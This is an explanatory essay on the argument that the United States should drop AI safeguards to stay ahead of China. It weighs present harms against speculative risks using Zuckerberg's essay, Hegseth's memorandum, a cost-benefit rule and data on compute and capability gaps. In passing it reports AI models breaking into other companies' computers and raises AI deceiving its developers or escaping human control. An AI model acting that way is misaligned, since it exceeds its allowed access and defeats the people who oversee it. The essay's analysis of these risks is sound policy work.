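# Accepting present AI harms to win a technology race, and postponing speculative risks

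## What the trade is and who proposes it

The race argument is that a country should drop, weaken or delay safeguards on artificial intelligence (AI) because those safeguards would help a rival country win the race to build the most capable systems. Politicians, officials and technology executives in the United States have made this argument since about 2018, nearly always with China as the rival. They have used it against antitrust bills, privacy rules, state AI laws and proposals to test powerful models before release.

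Suppose a legislature wants companies to check, before they release a new model, how readily it helps swindlers imitate a relative's voice on the phone, and the check takes a month. The check would prevent some people from losing their savings, but it would also delay the release by a month. That delay may matter if a Chinese company is close behind. How much it matters depends on how close the Chinese company is and what happens if it gets ahead.

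A *safeguard* here means any rule, test, liability or company practice meant to prevent harm from AI, including the voice check and a firm's own decision to hold a model back. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The *lead* is the number of months the rival needs to match the leader's current capability. *Drag* is the delay that a safeguard causes to the development or release of frontier models, which is one month in the example.

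*Present harm* is damage AI is already doing to identifiable people or groups, such as fraud, discrimination or pollution from data centres. A *speculative risk* is a possible future harm whose probability nobody can estimate from past cases. The usual example is people losing control of AI much more capable than themselves. The label is contentious because it can suggest that the danger is imaginary. A speculative risk can also become a present harm. Until recently, an AI model breaking into another company's computers was hypothetical. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that this had happened at least three times by August 2026, once with a model from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

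### Two claims that often come together

People who make the race argument often conflate two claims. The first is that winning justifies accepting present harms, which means weighing the value of a lead against injuries that anyone can see. The second is that uncertain future dangers can wait until more is known. This is a claim about when to act under uncertainty, and its merits don't depend on whether countries are competing.

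A person can accept present harms for the sake of the race, or favour postponing speculative risks, without doing both. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the argument in the AI policy publication Transformer. Yet in September 2026 he joined Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI in calling for "pacing" AI development amid fears of it going rogue, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). Someone with that outlook could accept a data centre's pollution for the sake of the lead and still refuse to postpone work on keeping AI under control. A consumer advocate might take the reverse position, wanting strict rules on AI fraud now while thinking it too early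 to legislate for machines that do not exist.

The meaning of "winning" also depends on what a person believes about the future. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." If AGI is not near, winning cannot mean reaching it first. David Sacks, then the administration's senior AI official, accordingly described victory as a world that runs on American technology, a goal closer to gaining market share than to winning a race. Transformer quotes both men.

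Hardly anyone in the history that follows states the first claim outright. Its proponents usually say that a rule will cause delay, without mentioning the people it would have protected.

### From antitrust to AI

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice. The following April Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, testified to Congress about a leak of Facebook users' data. A photographer captured his notes, which Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quoted. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that American technology companies are a key national asset and that "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook was a monopoly but did not press the point, and Zuckerberg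 did not use the China answer, according to a report preserved as News Sniffer's *Mark Zuckerberg's Own Data Disclosed After Senate Hearing*. He did use the argument on another subject, testifying that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors."

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has collected more examples from these years. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second in command, warned in 2019 that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. In 2021 an industry lobby whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills would endanger national security. Former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or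 linked to the big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made the same case against a federal privacy bill.

None of those rules concerned frontier models. Companies were using the race argument before most of the distinctive features of advanced AI appeared, which is some evidence that people didn't derive the argument from those features. The evidence isn't strong, because a bad argument about breaking up Facebook in 2018 could be a good one about model testing in 2026 if being ahead in the race matters more now than it did then.

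Believing that a country must win the AI race does not by itself commit anyone to accepting present harms in order to win it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, gave the race official standing in 2021. "We must win the AI competition," its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Robert Work, told Congress and the president in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, a digital service academy, and easier immigration for skilled workers. They also wanted democracies to build privacy-protecting standards into the technology, and they did not ask for safeguards to be lifted. The Biden administration drew a different conclusion from much the same premise, and in October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips.

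Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the argument in a June 2023 essay. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). His closing line on the West and China was "We win, they lose" (Fortune, 2023). He dismissed fears that AI would kill people, arguing that a machine has no goals and is no more likely to turn on its owner than a toaster is. This goes further than postponing the risk, because he did not think it was real. He acknowledged one present harm, that AI makes crime easier, but thought people could counter it with more AI, such as systems that let them prove who they are and which content is real.

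Two years later the argument had become standard in appeals to the White House. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and invited advice on a new AI Action Plan. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned in March that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." By Transformer's count, its submission mentioned China more than thirty times and in every proposal, including those for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Verdict reported that the company also told officials that differing state laws could give China an advantage. Google wrote in its submission that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition."

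In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race." That same month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Proponents said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium did not become law. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the thinking behind such measures the Regulation Sacrifice: giving up safety oversight in the belief that dominance in AI will bring security.

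Some arguments about the race had little to do with safeguards. In a further submission in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. A country could close that gap without giving up any of its AI safeguards.

### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg made the fullest recent statement of the argument in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay published on August 10, 2026. He wrote that the defining question is who will have access to "superintelligence," meaning AI beyond human capacity. He wants everyone to have it. People with competing interests would then check one another, and he expects this balance of power, more than restraint by the companies, to keep the world safe.

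Zuckerberg discusses China in a section on American leadership, which PPC Land, an advertising trade site, quotes at length. He argues that competitors copy any innovation within months, but people always want the most advanced model, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable." He concludes that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month," which is half of that lead, could add significant risk.

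In his essay, Zuckerberg objects only to safeguards that delay a model's public release. He is willing to have reviews during training, which need not delay it, and proposes that the leading companies give the government intermediate versions of new models to examine before training finishes. Meta's independent board would also have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The voice check described at the start of this section would be among the safeguards he objects to if it had to wait for the finished model.

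The second claim also appears in the passage on biological and chemical weapons. Zuckerberg calls for humility because there are few precedents for judging the danger. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has not become a frequent problem. His policy is to adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge." PPC Land points out that he specifies no threshold, monitoring or procedure for deciding. Those details matter because the first harmful example might be an epidemic.

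### The camps

Zuckerberg and Andreessen advocate trying to win the technology race. The replies to Zuckerberg's essay give a fair idea of who opposes them and how little those opponents may have in common.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is concerned about catastrophe. He pointed to the recent break-ins by AI models, asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something far smarter, and called on governments to facilitate a pause in advanced AI development. A critic replying at Tech Policy Press focused on present harms, faulting Meta's open models for producing racist claims for users who want to hear them and telling technology leaders to listen to people who want fewer data centres. AI Now also focuses on present harms. Both kinds of critic reject the race argument, but neither a pause on future models nor an audit of an existing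 hiring program would address both superintelligence and the harm to applicants whom that program has turned down.

Others want few rules for reasons unrelated to China, such as a belief that regulation smothers small firms or concentrates power. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety testing for powerful models, widely used economic arguments about innovation, while national security arguments seemed to work better in Washington, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Zuckerberg's reasons are also partly unrelated to China, since he told Axios that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others talk about. Even Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day," agreed with him about the value of open-source AI, which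 outsiders can inspect and modify.

One way to tell whether someone opposes a rule because of the race is to ask whether they would drop their objection if China adopted the same rule. A consistent race advocate should at least soften their objection, while someone who thinks the rule is bad for small firms would have no reason to change their mind.

### Who gains from the argument

Many of the people who make the race argument stand to profit if governments accept it. Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements, according to Responsible Statecraft. Meta also expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, which gives it a financial reason to oppose delays.

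Transformer reports that Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI." The firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI then launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain the upper hand. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million.

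The chip trade is a more telling case because companies there cite the same rivalry with China but favor opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, wants tighter controls. Each company's position suits its business. At least one must be wrong about what beating China requires, but it's impossible to tell which from their statements alone.

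A person's interest in a claim is a reason to discount their word, and here the discount should be large, but it is not a reason to think the claim false. Nvidia and Anthropic both have something to sell, but that alone cannot make both of them mistaken. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with a focus on global catastrophic risk, but that funding does not make Transformer's history wrong either.

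In 2017, Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. An official eventually decided that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch." The request for money was a good reason to ask Altman for proof, but only evidence from China could show whether the project existed.

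## The argument step by step

The motives of the people who make the race argument can't settle whether it is sound. Their speeches don't settle it either, because they usually leave some of the steps out. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. There is a race that a country can win.
2. Losing the race would be very bad.
3. Safeguards cost enough time to affect who wins.
4. The present harms that safeguards would prevent are smaller than the loss, or somebody can repair them afterwards.
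5. Uncertain future dangers can wait until the country has won.

The conclusion that a country should accept present harms depends on premises 1 to 4. If safeguards cause hardly any delay, for instance, dropping them lets people lose their savings to voice-cloning fraud and gains the country almost nothing in the race. The conclusion does not depend on premise 5, because a government could cancel the check on voice cloning and still keep every rule about AI escaping human control.

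The conclusion that a country should postpone action on speculative risks depends on premise 5. Someone who wants to wait because of the race also needs premises 1 to 3, but someone who wants to wait to learn more, whatever China does, doesn't need them. Some safeguards protect against both present harms and speculative risks. For example, a general test of a frontier model before release might reveal both an ability to commit fraud and a tendency to deceive its developers, so the case for dropping that test needs all five premises.

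American officials and lobbyists often assert the first three premises. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples in order to rebut them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. A technology lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." Trump expressed the second premise more mildly in September 2026, when he said that without winning AI "we're going to be put in a very bad position" (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*).

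Few people say anything like premise 4. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) came close by calling it realistic to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small." That expresses a hope that the damage will be small but offers no reason to expect it. Laffin also thinks Americans no longer share the morality that regulation requires. If that is right, effective safeguards were never available and the country gives up nothing by racing.

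The clause about repair in premise 4 needs care too. A bank can refund stolen savings, but nobody can give job applicants back the years they lost because a biased hiring program rejected them. Even where a government could compensate people later, it might not do so.

### Hegseth's memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, to the senior leaders of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins," he came close to stating the whole trade in one sentence, telling them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..."

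An AI model is *aligned* to the extent that it does what the people responsible for it intend. A misaligned model might pursue the wrong goal, or pursue the right goal by means those people would forbid. The armed forces use different terms for much the same idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* explains that a system is steerable if it follows the commander's intent and controllable if people can correct it when it departs from that intent.

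Hegseth did not define "alignment". Arbel and Tokson take him to mean alignment between humans and AI, which is the usual sense in the field. But elsewhere in the memorandum "aligned" means in agreement with White House policy, so he may have been telling offices to stop waiting for one another to agree. The first reading seems likelier in a document about fielding AI models, and it is the one critics have answered.

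The orders around the sentence give it practical effect. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" had to be removed. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him promising a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" in his speech on the strategy, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to January 12.

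The memorandum governs how the military uses AI, not what the law requires of AI companies, but its reasoning is the same as the race argument's. The safeguard in question is testing before deployment. Hegseth had a serious point, because a soldier whose enemy has better software may die for lack of an update, and commanders have always had to use imperfect tools.

But he asked the department to approach tradeoffs "as if we were at war," which rests on the large assumption that delay is as harmful in peacetime as in war. During a war, people die each month for lack of a better system, whereas a month's delay in peacetime slightly raises the chance of losing a war that may never come. That added risk could still be serious, but someone has to estimate it.

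Hegseth also applied a single ranking of the two risks to the whole department, although its uses of AI differ enormously. A model that misreads a supply form wastes an afternoon, but the department also uses AI to select targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American commanders used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the opening day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Speed probably doesn't outweigh imperfect alignment by a similar margin in both jobs.

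The department can't know where speed outweighs the risk of misalignment without measuring how often its models go wrong. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the department now judges success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact," but his memorandum contains no order to measure alignment. Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In June Trump signed a national security memorandum that made assurance, meaning work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry note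 that he named no office to do this work and directed no money to it.

The memorandum also fits badly with premise 5. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future." If the race has no foreseeable end, promising to deal with alignment after winning it sets no date for doing so.

### Abiri's three premises

Abiri, who coined the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for this plan, summarizes it as winning the race first and dealing with the harms later. He reduces it to three premises and argues that none is justified.

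One premise, which he calls *durable lead*, is that a burst of unregulated speed produces a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. A second, *low drag*, is that safeguards impose costs or delays large enough to matter in the race. A third, *net security benefit*, is that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri's "low drag" premise is that safeguards cause substantial delay. "High drag" would have been a better name, since drag here means delay and most readers would take "low drag" to mean that safeguards cause little delay. Someone who believed that would have no reason to drop a safeguard for the sake of the race.

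Abiri holds that all three premises must be true for the sacrifice to make sense. This seems too strict in the case of the durable lead, because the argument only requires that being ahead is worth something, even if the lead doesn't last. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and Zuckerberg values an advantage of only two months.

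Abiri also attributes a broader claim to his opponents than they need. He says they believe that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk. But someone who wants to cancel one month-long test only has to believe that this month is worth more than whatever the test would prevent. Refuting the general claim would leave many of these particular claims unrefuted.

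His third premise is narrower than premise 4 in the list above because it compares only gains and losses in security. If a biased program refuses a woman a loan, she may be no less safe from foreign attack, but her loss is still a present harm, and a government that accepts it to win the race has to count it.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose a government is considering whether to drop one safeguard. Let Δp be the amount by which dropping it would raise the chance of winning the race, and let V be how much more winning is worth than losing. The expected gain from dropping the safeguard is then Δp·V.

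Against this the government has to set H, the present harm that the safeguard would have prevented. Dropping the safeguard might also raise the chance of a catastrophe by some amount, Δr. If the catastrophe would cost C, that adds an expected loss of Δr·C. The government should drop the safeguard only if

Δp·V > H + Δr·C

Arbel and Tokson complain that talk of a race has displaced the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to medicines, power plants and cars. This rule is a simple version of that analysis. It leaves out the money companies would save by not complying, which would count in favour of dropping the safeguard. It also gives a lost dollar the same weight whoever loses it, which many people would dispute. Still, anyone who uses the rule has to say what they believe about each quantity.

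Suppose, using invented figures, that winning the race is worth $10 trillion more than losing it, and that dropping the safeguard would cause $20 billion of present harm.

- If dropping it raises the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain is $10 billion. That is half the present harm, so the trade fails before anyone has mentioned catastrophe.
- If dropping it raises the chance of winning by 1 percentage point, the expected gain is $100 billion. The trade succeeds unless Δr·C exceeds the remaining $80 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, as much as defeat, that happens once dropping the safeguard adds more than 0.8 percentage points to its probability. If a catastrophe would cost ten times as much, the limit falls to 0.08 percentage points.

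In both cases defeat is 500 times as bad as the present harm, yet the trade fails in one and can succeed in the other. The size of V alone therefore can't show whether the trade is worthwhile. A speaker who describes the horrors of Chinese dominance is describing V, but the audience also needs to know how much this particular safeguard changes the odds of defeat. Premise 4 can lead to the same mistake, because it compares present harm with the whole loss from defeat. Present harm should instead be compared with the small part of that loss that dropping the safeguard would avert.

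The size of Δp depends partly on drag and partly on the lead. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead in November 2026 at six to nine months. A month's delay would use up between a ninth and a sixth of it. That fraction is not a probability, because a country can lose a month of its lead and still be ahead when the race is decided.

Δp could even be negative. Kane and Chaudhry argue that when the military rushes a model into service before anyone has studied how it fails, its operators learn not to trust it and work around it. The department would then have given up its tests and got less use out of AI. Their argument is more telling than it would be from an opponent of military AI, because they support rapid adoption.

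Arbel and Tokson mainly object to premise 1. They point out that the space race ended with the Moon landing, whereas competition in AI has no finish line, and a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival. They are probably right that the race metaphor misleads, but the rule still works without it. If nobody ever wins, Δp·V can stand for the value of the extra time a country spends in the lead. Arbel and Tokson accept that American superiority has some value of this kind, but they reject treating a marginal benefit as though it overrode everything else.

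A race advocate might reply that the rule is applied to one safeguard at a time, while the danger comes from their combined effect, as the lobbyist complained about state laws. But accumulation alone doesn't change the result. Twenty safeguards like the one with the 0.1-point effect would together cost $200 billion in expected gains and prevent $400 billion of harm. The objection holds only if delays compound, so that twenty laws delay a company much more than twenty times as long as one does. That may be true of contradictory laws, but it would be a reason to make them consistent before abolishing them.

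### Counting one uncertain danger and leaving out another

Defeat by a rival with better AI is also an uncertain future danger. No country has lost its independence because another had more capable AI models, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. The same is true of losing control of AI. Anyone who counts the danger of defeat but leaves out other uncertain dangers therefore has to explain why.

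Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a sharper version of this objection in reply to an essay by Amodei. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

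Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning of both a Chinese lead and AI that escapes human control. That seems unfair to Amodei, who at least counts both dangers. The objection works better against people who imagine extremely powerful AI when they estimate V and ordinary software when they estimate C. Krishnan and Sacks avoid this inconsistency by treating victory as the spread of American technology. But then V is something like the value of market share and can't also include national survival.

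Someone can consistently believe that V is very large and Δr is very small. AI might be an immensely powerful tool with no tendency to act on its own, which is roughly Andreessen's view. But this is a claim about how AI works, and rivalry with China is not evidence for it. Even if the claim is true, misuse is still a danger, because a perfectly obedient model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

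The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that loss of control over AI has no precedent, whereas states have competed throughout history and strong ones have often coerced weak ones. The reply also has a basis in theory. Abiri traces the security case for racing to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that peace is more likely when one side is much stronger, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker would be foolish to.

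This reply has some force, because history gives good reason to think that losing to a hostile power can be terrible. It is therefore reasonable to be surer about V than about C. But the calculation also needs Δp, and no precedent shows how a month of AI testing would affect the balance between two great powers. Some of the precedents that do exist are discouraging for race advocates. Arbel and Tokson observe that even before the digital era, weapons developed in one country spread rapidly to others with the means to build them.

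The lack of a precedent also doesn't make a danger improbable. Nobody has lost control of an AI much more capable than people because nobody has had one yet. Someone who accepts the trade in the example has to be confident that dropping the safeguard adds less than 0.8 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the lack of a precedent doesn't justify that confidence. AI models have also already broken into other companies' computers. Those incidents were small, but they are some evidence, though weak, about much more capable systems.

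The reply therefore justifies, at most, giving catastrophe less weight than defeat. A government that halved Δr·C because the evidence is poor would raise the limit in the example from 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, but it would still have to ask whether the safeguard changes the risk of catastrophe by more than that. Leaving catastrophe out altogether would need a further argument, such as the claim that action now would be wasted because people will know much more later.

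Haste can also cause dangers that have precedents. In the spring of 2026 an American analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to a CNN report that Ornedo (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons, a detail that The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also reports. The analyst used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report, which circulated widely in the military. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and found that it was false.

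CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon would not discuss specific intelligence reports. The chatbot's mistake also looks more like unreliability than a model pursuing its own goal. But the sources connected it with a push to adopt AI quickly across the military without a single standard for verifying what the tools produce. Bad intelligence has long been a way for rival powers to clash at sea and end up in a war neither intended, so a government that drops its checks to be safer from China has to count the added risk of such a clash.

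## Whether speed buys a lasting lead and more security

A government that drops a safeguard may gain a month in the AI race. The extra month helps only if the government is still ahead when being ahead matters, and it makes up for the harm the safeguard would have prevented only if being ahead makes people safer.

### How far ahead the United States is

In November 2026, Dan Wang estimated that the United States had a lead of six to nine months. This is an informed judgment, since no single test of capability produces such a number. The estimate may be too low if American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, because outsiders can only compare the models they can use.

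In 2024 and early 2025, the gap between the best American and Chinese models seemed to be closing fast. Abiri's main evidence that leads don't last comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them, the best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024 and only 1.7% higher by February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

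These figures are old now, and they may have exaggerated the change even when they were new. An exam can't show which of two models is better if both answer nearly all of it correctly, and Arena voters may ask many questions that a weaker model handles just as well.

Computing power is easier to measure, and the gap in it is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite photographs and used its capacity to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the buildings probably held. They concluded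 that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of Colossus 2's.

The method gives a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 chips. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the size of Colossus 2, and it matches the size that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects for early 2028. Comparing single sites could mislead if China had many more of them, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

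Chip production is just as lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects the memory gap between the two companies to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

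The United States therefore has far more computing power but only a modest lead in capability. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that by early 2025 the United States already had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and China had 15%. Abiri infers that even an enormous advantage in resources doesn't produce a durable lead. A race advocate could reply that the United States would have no lead without those chips. The evidence fits either reading, because nobody can observe how the two countries would compare if they had equal chips.

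The most durable part of the American advantage is hardware, and a month of testing doesn't reduce the number of chips the United States has. Export policy could matter much more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the United States has since allowed H200 sales to China under certain conditions. A government that permits large sales of this kind but refuses a one-month test to protect its lead is being inconsistent, unless it thinks that keeping China dependent on American chips is worth more than the computing power China gains.

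### How capability spreads

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. In 2023, developers released about two-thirds of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) as open source, according to figures Abiri cites. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked that March, and outsiders soon built a family of models on them. Intruders stole details of OpenAI's internal work the same year.

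Followers also benefit from cheaper methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one from OpenAI, while American competitors had spent roughly $100 million. Abiri concedes that DeepSeek's total development cost was probably much higher. He also notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and that people take know-how with them when they change jobs. But that percentage measures where people studied, not where they work, so it could just as well be evidence of America's ability to attract them.

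Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that pushing the frontier forward is generally harder than catching up with it. A leader has to pay for the ideas that fail, while a follower knows that the advance is possible and often has a fair idea of how to achieve it.

*Distillation* is an especially direct way to catch up. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale." Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. It is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It is less clear how much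 distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, the case against safeguards that delay a release is weaker. Chinese companies can't distil a model until they can use it. If a test delays an American model's release by a month, it also delays the copying by a month, so the United States loses less than a month of its lead. If all Chinese progress came from copying released models, the delay wouldn't shrink the lead at all. The actual loss is surely somewhere between zero and a month, since Chinese companies also do plenty of their own research. Zuckerberg ignores this effect, even though his complaint is about delays to release.

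Some safeguards could even lengthen the lead. A rule requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft might slow their own engineers a little but do much more to slow a rival that relies on stealing.

Abiri's account of how capability spreads has a gap, though, because a stolen or copied model still needs chips to run on. The lead may last only months if it depends on a country's best single model. But a rival with the same model and a small fraction of the chips can run far fewer copies at once, so it remains well behind if the lead depends on the number of copies. Abiri reports the difference in computing power but treats it mainly as an advantage that has failed to produce better models.

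### What a few months are worth

The best argument that a lead of months matters starts with the speed of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely about software.

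Suppose that Chinese models follow the same curve six months behind. American models can then do tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

The best public models have reached a time horizon of up to 27 hours, so the rival's would have reached about eight and a half. That is roughly the difference between a task that takes a person one working day and one that takes more than three. A nine-month lead would make the leader's time horizon 5.7 times as long as the rival's, and a one-month lead would make it 1.2 times as long.

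A lead of a few months used to matter less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a six-month lead would mean a time horizon only 1.8 times as long. Zuckerberg therefore has a better reason to worry about short delays than he would have had a few years ago.

The calculation rests on uncertain estimates. When METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. For one leading model, the upper bound was 2.3 times the central estimate, an error almost as large as the gap in question. Timing errors may matter less in a comparison, because they affect both countries' models. A more serious limit is that the calculation covers checkable software tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged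 none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A threefold advantage in checkable software tasks may be a much smaller advantage, or none, in planning a military campaign.

Fast doubling also doesn't make a lead last longer. In the example, the rival reaches 27 hours six months later. During those six months, the leader's models can do things that the rival's can't, but this settles the race only if the leader can do something decisive in that time.

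However, a lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of this at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup.

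Suppose the leader now progresses at twice the old pace while the rival, six months behind, continues at the old pace. After a year, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival has made 12, so the lead has grown from 6 months to 18. Now suppose the rival's models also double the speed of its research once they become good enough, six months after the leader's did. The rival then follows the same path as the leader and stays six months behind.

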